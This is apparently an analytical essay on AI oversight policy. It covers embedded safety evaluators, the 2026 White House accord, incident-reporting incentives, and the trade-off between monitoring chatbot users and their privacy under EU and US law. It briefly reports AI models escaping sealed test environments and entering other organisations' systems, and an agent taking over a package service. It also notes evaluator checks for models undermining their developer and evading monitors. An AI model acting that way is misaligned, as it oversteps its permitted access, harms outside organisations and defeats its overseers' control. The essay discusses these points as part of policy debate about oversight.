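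Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Its staff may still do honest work, but a critical report could put a valuable partnership at risk.

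On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern models in training and internal use. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developer during internal use and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Nobody could answer these questions using only the model's public version.

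The terms are much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

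OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored another alert like the one in June. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

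Evaluators depend on employees to point out what the documents leave out, but employees may also be reluctant to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. They believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

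### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

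For two months the accord had few deadlines. Officials and the companies set some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

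OpenAI says its November agreements are part of keeping its commitments under the accord. The other results were still to come in early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies had kept their commitments. The accord is weaker than a law in one respect, because the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the published milestones don't require the auditors to send findings to the government. An auditor who found a serious failure would therefore mainly have to persuade the company to act.

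The science of testing also limits what auditors can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An auditor can confirm that a company has a monitoring team more easily than they can confirm that the team would catch another runaway agent.

### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

In both the EU and California, the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns of it. A company that monitors carefully will have more to report, and may look more dangerous than a competitor that barely monitors. Plaintiffs can also use its records against it in court. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's staff had read the killer's messages.

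The incentive can be written as a simple comparison. Let *R* be what an average report costs a company in legal fees and lost business. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders discover an incident the company missed, and *F* the penalty for failing to look. Ignoring any benefit the company gets from fixing the fault, it saves money by looking only if:

*d* × *F* > *R*

If a report costs $2 million and outsiders discover one missed incident in ten, the penalty must exceed $20 million for the expected penalty to be larger than the cost of reporting. A penalty of $1 million, California's maximum, would be too low even if outsiders discovered every incident. The EU's maximum could be high enough for a large company, but only if the AI Office can show that the company's monitoring was inadequate. The Code's loose wording makes that hard.

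Lawmakers can also reduce *R*. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with data-breach notices, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but expresses doubt that the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable, because the AI Office both receives the reports and can seek fines.

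Aviation separated those jobs after a 1974 crash. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days and it involved no crime or accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

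This is good evidence that confidentiality can encourage people to report, but AI companies differ from pilots. A pilot usually knows when she has nearly crashed, and she would have died with her passengers. A developer may not notice a near miss unless it pays for monitoring, and the people at risk are mostly strangers. Confidentiality makes it easier to report problems honestly, but it can't replace a duty to look for them. Aviation also never relied on confidential reports alone. Authorities must investigate crashes publicly, and the immunity does not cover them.

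California keeps incident reports confidential, but the state that receives them can still fine the developer, and other developers may learn nothing until an anonymised summary appears months later. The EU's Code defines near misses but doesn't require a separate incident report for each one, so an agent that takes over a company's package service without harming anyone may not appear in any incident report. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered other organisations' systems. With a confidential channel for near misses, the company that noticed the problem first could have warned the other.

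## Oversight of catastrophic misuse and surveillance of ordinary users

Developers' reports to governments start with software that scans what users type. Nearly all of these users have done nothing wrong, but a very few might be planning to kill thousands of people. Some people therefore want companies to monitor every user closely. Others want chats to be almost as confidential as a conversation with a doctor, and a third group would limit close monitoring to the most dangerous models, subjects or customers.

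### The case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a technology that let a small group destroy a city with cheap materials. Punishing offenders afterwards would not be enough, because someone among billions of people would still be willing to use the technology. A society with it might survive only if it could watch everyone and step in before an attack. Bostrom acknowledged that the same surveillance could serve a tyrant, and did not claim that any existing technology was this dangerous.

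Biology is probably where AI comes closest to his example. Someone who wants to release an engineered disease may be an ordinary customer with no criminal record, so nobody can choose in advance whom to monitor. An automated check also intrudes very little on most innocent users, since no person reads their words unless the check flags them.

Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody uses a chatbot to carry out an attack that kills a million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If monitoring a billion users prevents one such attack in ten, it saves an average of 100 lives a year, or one for every 10 million people monitored. Many would accept that. But if it prevents only one attack in 1,000, it saves an average of one life a year for all billion people monitored. Supporters of monitoring therefore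 need to show both that an attack would be catastrophic and that monitoring would often stop it.

### The case for confidentiality

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as letters and emails. It cites people who ask a chatbot how to escape an abusive relationship or stay safe at a protest. Most of its demands concern government access to chat logs. It wants police to get a warrant, and it wants companies to fight bulk orders, warn users before handing over their data and publish the number of requests they receive. It also wants companies to reduce the data that police could obtain, which conflicts more directly with storing chats for safety.

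Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. Google already scans Gmail for images of child abuse, which weakens his comparison. But that scan looks for a narrow class of illegal images, while a monitor for dangerous intentions has to interpret what people mean and will more often be wrong.

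Confidentiality can also save lives, since people who fear being reported may hide the violent thoughts they most need help with. This is one reason doctors keep patients' secrets. But therapists may break confidentiality over a serious threat, so the comparison with medicine supports narrow exceptions more than absolute confidentiality.

### Closer monitoring for a few

Anthropic already sorts its models by capability and applies its 30-day storage rule only to Covered Models. Developers can also sort requests by subject, for example by sending only questions about viruses to a stricter check. They can sort by customer too, as they do when they vet researchers for access to looser safeguards.

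This approach is appealing because danger is concentrated in the most capable models. A nurse who wants help with a parking fine doesn't need one of those models, so nobody needs to keep her exchange for 30 days to check for weapons development.

Tiers don't entirely spare a user who asks about parking, because software still has to scan her question to determine its topic. They mainly limit what is stored and what staff read. They can also cover more everyday conversations over time, as ordinary products move to newer models that are subject to rules written for exceptional danger. A developer that wants to avoid this would have to remove models from the list of those covered, as well as add them.

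### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. An attacker who waits that long may be able to run a comparable model on his own hardware, where no developer can see what he asks.

Suppose a new closed model is the first that can help with a certain attack, and an open-weight model can do the same four months later. If the people who want to attempt the attack start at random times over two years, only about a sixth of them will start before the open-weight model is available. Monitoring can catch the rest only if they choose the closed model anyway.

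Some attackers will avoid monitoring by using open-weight models. But running a large one requires expensive hardware, and if an attacker rents it, the cloud host may monitor them. Offenders also tend to use what is convenient. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose Claude Code, although they could have used open-weight models. However, the known cases involve people whom monitoring caught, so they are weak evidence of how many others avoided it.

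A four-month delay can also be useful. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's makers can use that time to fix them. Defenders get this head start with every generation of models. It helps less against disease, because four months is a short time to develop a vaccine and give it to a population. Monitoring may lengthen the delay if it stops other companies from copying a closed model through thousands of false accounts.

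The estimate is also an average for general ability. The gap may be wider for a particular dangerous skill, especially if developers of open-weight models remove texts about that skill from their training data. It may be narrower if someone trains an open-weight model specifically for that skill.

Monitoring therefore works best against people who are careless or in a hurry, and worst against patient groups with money. This supports watching the newest models closely, but does little to justify storing chats with a model when anyone can download an equally capable one.

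Some alternatives to chat monitoring work whichever model an attacker uses. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism, and governments restrict the sale of certain chemicals. These measures affect only people who order DNA or restricted chemicals, so they are much less intrusive than reading a billion conversations. They have gaps, since not every DNA supplier checks its orders and a cyberattack needs no special materials. But they weaken any claim that chat monitoring is the only thing preventing a novice from starting a plague.

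### Do people stop asking?

People may avoid lawful questions if they think someone is watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation predicts this effect for chatbots but cites no study. The best-known measurements come from Wikipedia and Google searches after Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed the extent of US government surveillance.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the June 2013 leaks, views fell by about 20% and the long-term trend turned from rising to falling. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how likely various search terms were to get them into trouble with the government, then compared Google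 searches for those terms before and after the leaks. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble fell by roughly 2%.

Neither study could survey readers about why they stayed away. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, although both studies compared the sensitive subjects with others to reduce the effect of this. The difference between 20% and 2% may be partly due to the choice of subjects.

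Nobody has published a comparable measurement for chatbots, and the Wikipedia figure is a poor substitute. People reveal more about themselves to a chatbot than to a search engine, so they have more to fear. But they may also get more help from it, and they may worry less about a company's safety check than about a spy agency.

Many users may not yet know enough about monitoring to be deterred by it. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* cites a survey in which 75% of respondents did not know that law enforcement could subpoena their chats. DuckDuckGo, which ran the survey, sells privacy, so it has an interest in the result. The same article reports that a Florida woman faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's system flagged her Claude conversations for human review and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude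 as a diary without knowing that staff could read it. If stories like this spread, users could suddenly start avoiding sensitive topics. Developers could measure this with the aggregate tools they already have, by counting questions about topics such as depression or abortion before and after such a story.

### Europe's dispute over private messages

The European Union has argued about a similar problem since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. Under the proposal, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, a court or independent authority could have ordered a service to scan its users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. An order could have lasted up to 24 months for abuse material and 12 months for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online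 to abuse them. Member states could not agree on compulsory scanning, and in October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired their talks, proposed dropping it.

Meanwhile, some companies scanned for child abuse by choice. EU rules on the privacy of electronic communications restrict this, so lawmakers agreed a temporary exemption in 2021, extended it in 2024 and let it lapse on 3 April 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*). In July they revived it until 3 April 2028, but it no longer covers messaging services with end-to-end encryption. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo carry out such scans, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* adds that a company may send a suspected case to the authorities only after a person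 has confirmed it.

The EU is now negotiating the permanent law. The table is based mainly on leaked papers described by Reuter and *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

| Rules or proposal | What companies may look for | Whose messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary exemption, to April 2028 | Child sexual abuse material | Any user's, if the company chooses to scan | Excluded |
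| At least nine member states | Known images, new images and grooming | Any user's | Provisionally excluded in earlier talks |
| Ireland, which now chairs the member states' talks (late November) | A permanent exemption, plus compulsory detection orders | Any user's under the exemption; narrower groups under an order | Drops the explicit exclusion |
| European Parliament | Known images only | Specific users', after a judge approves | Excluded |

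The negotiators aim to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they fail, the temporary exemption continues.

Supporters of the scanning include the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, which says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy, and Spain's representative, who told colleagues that groups in his country had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. But Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, says that mass surveillance without suspicion is incompatible with the rule of law even when companies do it voluntarily. His association fears that dropping the encryption clause would let companies search messages on a person's phone before they are encrypted. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft says it is ridiculous to call mass scanning combined with new orders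 a compromise between the two.

The easiest part of the EU's task, detecting known abuse images, has no good equivalent for AI misuse. Software can compare a photograph with a list of those images and seldom make a mistake, but there is no such list of sentences that reveal a plan to make a weapon. A monitor for weapons has to interpret people's words, as a grooming detector does, and grooming detection is one of the most disputed parts of the EU talks.

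A chatbot ordinarily has to process a user's text to answer it, whereas two people can exchange encrypted messages without any company reading them. Running a classifier on the text while the chatbot answers therefore adds less intrusion than scanning people's private messages to each other. Storing the conversation afterwards, or letting staff read it, adds much more intrusion than the classifier does.

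The Parliament's demand for a suspect and a judge's approval suits that second step well, but not the first. In child-abuse cases, victims, relatives and undercover officers can lead the police to a suspect, but a lone person planning a biological attack may give no sign of it except in the chat. It could therefore be reasonable to check everyone's chats automatically, even if staff need specific grounds for suspicion before reading them.

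The exemption's history should also worry anyone who accepts temporary monitoring. Lawmakers agreed to it as a short-term measure, and five years later governments want to make it permanent. According to Digitale Gesellschaft, the Commission's own assessment still hasn't clearly established whether mass scanning is proportionate. Lawmakers who allow monitoring of chatbots could avoid this by requiring figures on wrong reports and real cases from the first day, and ending the permission if they don't receive them.

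### From weapons to other purposes

A monitor built to find weapons can soon serve other purposes. Staff can edit the written policy behind a classifier, so adding fraud or insults to politicians takes little work. Governments that wanted to read everyone's words once had to pay people to do it, and AI has removed much of that cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the US government had a dispute in 2026, reportedly in part because the company wanted to stop officials from using its models for domestic mass surveillance. A company that resists such a use may later allow it or come under new ownership.

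US investigators have already used or sought chat logs in cases of ordinary crime, including arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 US court cases in two years. Not all of these cases involved monitoring. In the vandalism case, police found the chats on a phone that the suspect let them search.

The copyright case against OpenAI came closer to the problem, because the court ordered the company to preserve people's chats for a purpose unrelated to them. EFF objected that the order relied on unsupported claims that people who delete chats are probably hiding copyright infringement. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". He may be right, but he was responding to violence by one person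 rather than an attack that could kill thousands, and far more innocent people say things that sound like signs of such violence.

In China, monitoring can extend to dissent because the ban on illegal content covers political speech and providers must report what they find. Democracies have more protection against this, but much of it depends on laws that a new government could change.

Google's experience with location data illustrates how fast police demand for stored records can grow. US police can use a geofence warrant to ask a company which phones were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In July 2025 Google moved these records from its own servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer such warrants, whereas a promise to use the data sparingly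 would have left it able to.

### What the law lets governments obtain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts two limits on expanding this monitoring. Under purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Under data minimisation, it may process only the data it needs for the stated purpose. A developer that stores chats to detect weapons research would therefore have trouble justifying their use for advertising. It should also be able to explain why it needs to keep every exchange for 30 days instead of a sample for a week. Anthropic has published no figures that would show this.

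The GDPR gives users much weaker protection against governments, because lawmakers can create necessary and proportionate exceptions for criminal investigations. Purpose limitation may stop a company from volunteering its logs to the police merely because it is convenient, but it won't override a valid court order.

In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It generally doesn't apply when a company scans its own service by choice. This is one reason US law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but not to look for it. If the government ordered the search, courts might treat the company as its agent and require a warrant.

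The third-party doctrine is a large exception to the Fourth Amendment. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not expect privacy in records he had voluntarily given to his bank. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave most online data unprotected. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to apply it to 127 days of phone-location records. It reasoned that the records revealed too much about a person's life and that people could hardly avoid creating them, since a phone is almost indispensable.

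The court went further in *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres, and Google gave them three names. The justices held by six votes to three that this was a search, although it covered only a short period. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Elena Kagan compared location records to emails and documents that people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

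A chat log closely resembles those documents, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, caution that *Chatrie* is a ruling about location. They think *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals-court decision, gives better support because it required a warrant for the content of emails. The Stored Communications Act also requires a warrant for much stored content, and lawyers on a panel reported by Perkins Coie thought it likely to cover many chatbots. The panel also warned that users of agents or plug-ins may have a weaker claim to privacy, since more companies can see the text.

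State courts have disagreed about the privacy of search histories, the nearest comparison to AI chats. In 2023, Colorado's Supreme Court found a right to privacy in them under the state's constitution. Fallon reports that Pennsylvania's highest court later held that users generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. As of July 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court had not ruled on chats, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski.

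Investigators already use warrants to obtain a named suspect's chats. That June, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel one for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. Investigators can also use a reverse warrant, which requires a company to identify the person who typed particular words. In September 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by a username, but he had told an undercover officer about two of his ChatGPT prompts. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents obtained a warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify the user.

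That request was narrow, because probably only one person had typed those exact words around that date. A warrant for everyone who had asked about abortion pills would use the same method but be much broader. Stanford CIS (2025), a law-school research centre, argues that reverse warrants are overbroad by nature because they search everyone's data to find a suspect, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with one.

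Published counts of government requests can obscure how many people's chats were searched. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are two years old, and they are small for a service of its size. But a reverse warrant counts as one request even if the company has to search millions of people's chats to answer it. EFF therefore asks companies to count bulk orders separately.

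### Altman's proposed privilege

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (September 2025) proposed that conversations with AI should have the same kind of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, arguing that people increasingly take the same private questions to AI. This protection, called privilege, can stop a court from obtaining what a client told her lawyer.

Courts have not accepted this so far. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude when it arrested him for fraud in November 2025, and his lawyers claimed privilege. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim, reasoning that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's terms allowed the company to keep and disclose what he typed. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* reports that some federal courts have since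 protected material that people prepared with AI for civil lawsuits, under a separate rule.

Rakoff's second reason suggests that monitoring can weaken users' legal protection. The more clearly a company warns that it may read and report chats, the easier it is to argue that they were never confidential. The court in *Warshak* also left open whether customers could still expect privacy if their email provider announced that it would monitor their messages. In *Chatrie*, however, the justices rejected the argument that Google's users had given up their privacy by letting the company collect their data. A statute could settle the conflict by stating that safety checks do not remove users' protection against government searches.

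Altman's proposal includes exceptions to user privacy. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and staff might read chats about threats to life, plans to harm others or a huge cyberattack. These exceptions resemble those to a therapist's duty of confidentiality, but OpenAI would decide when they apply. For teenagers, Altman puts safety ahead of privacy. To identify them, OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, which would mean analysing adults' behaviour as well.

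OpenAI would also benefit from a legal privilege that kept chatbot conversations out of court. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, the conversation might be the best evidence against its maker. Lawmakers could prevent the company from using the privilege to protect itself by giving the privilege to the user, as the law does with lawyers' clients. The user or their family could then choose to reveal the chat.

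### Why a bank gets more privacy than a patient

Businesses can buy zero data retention or keep safety records in their own cloud accounts. Individual subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude can't get either, even though they may ask about more sensitive matters, such as cancer, than a business does.

Safety justifies part of the difference. The developer knows who the bank is, and the bank has staff who can investigate an alert, while a private customer who reviewed her own alerts would be judging her own conduct.

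Developers also treat large customers and consumers differently for reasons unrelated to the danger they pose, and bargaining power is a large one. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, large customers objected, and within three months it had exempted some of them. An individual who objects can cancel a subscription, but the developer will hardly notice. Banks and law firms also have regulators and clients who demand strict terms. Developers have a commercial reason to keep consumers' chats, because many consumers let them train on the text.

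Not all the protections require a security team. Confidential computing can hide text from a developer's staff while software checks it, and an individual user would not need her own storage. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was developing ways to keep data private even from its employees. When the company began testing Private Inference in November 2026, it invited business customers. Cost may be one reason it started with them, since the system needs special computing capacity and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

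For now, how well a user's question is protected can depend on who bought the service. A hospital may have arranged for the developer of its assistant to store nothing a patient types, including a question about a tumour. If she asks ChatGPT the same question at home, OpenAI stores the conversation in her account until she deletes it, and usually for up to 30 days after that.
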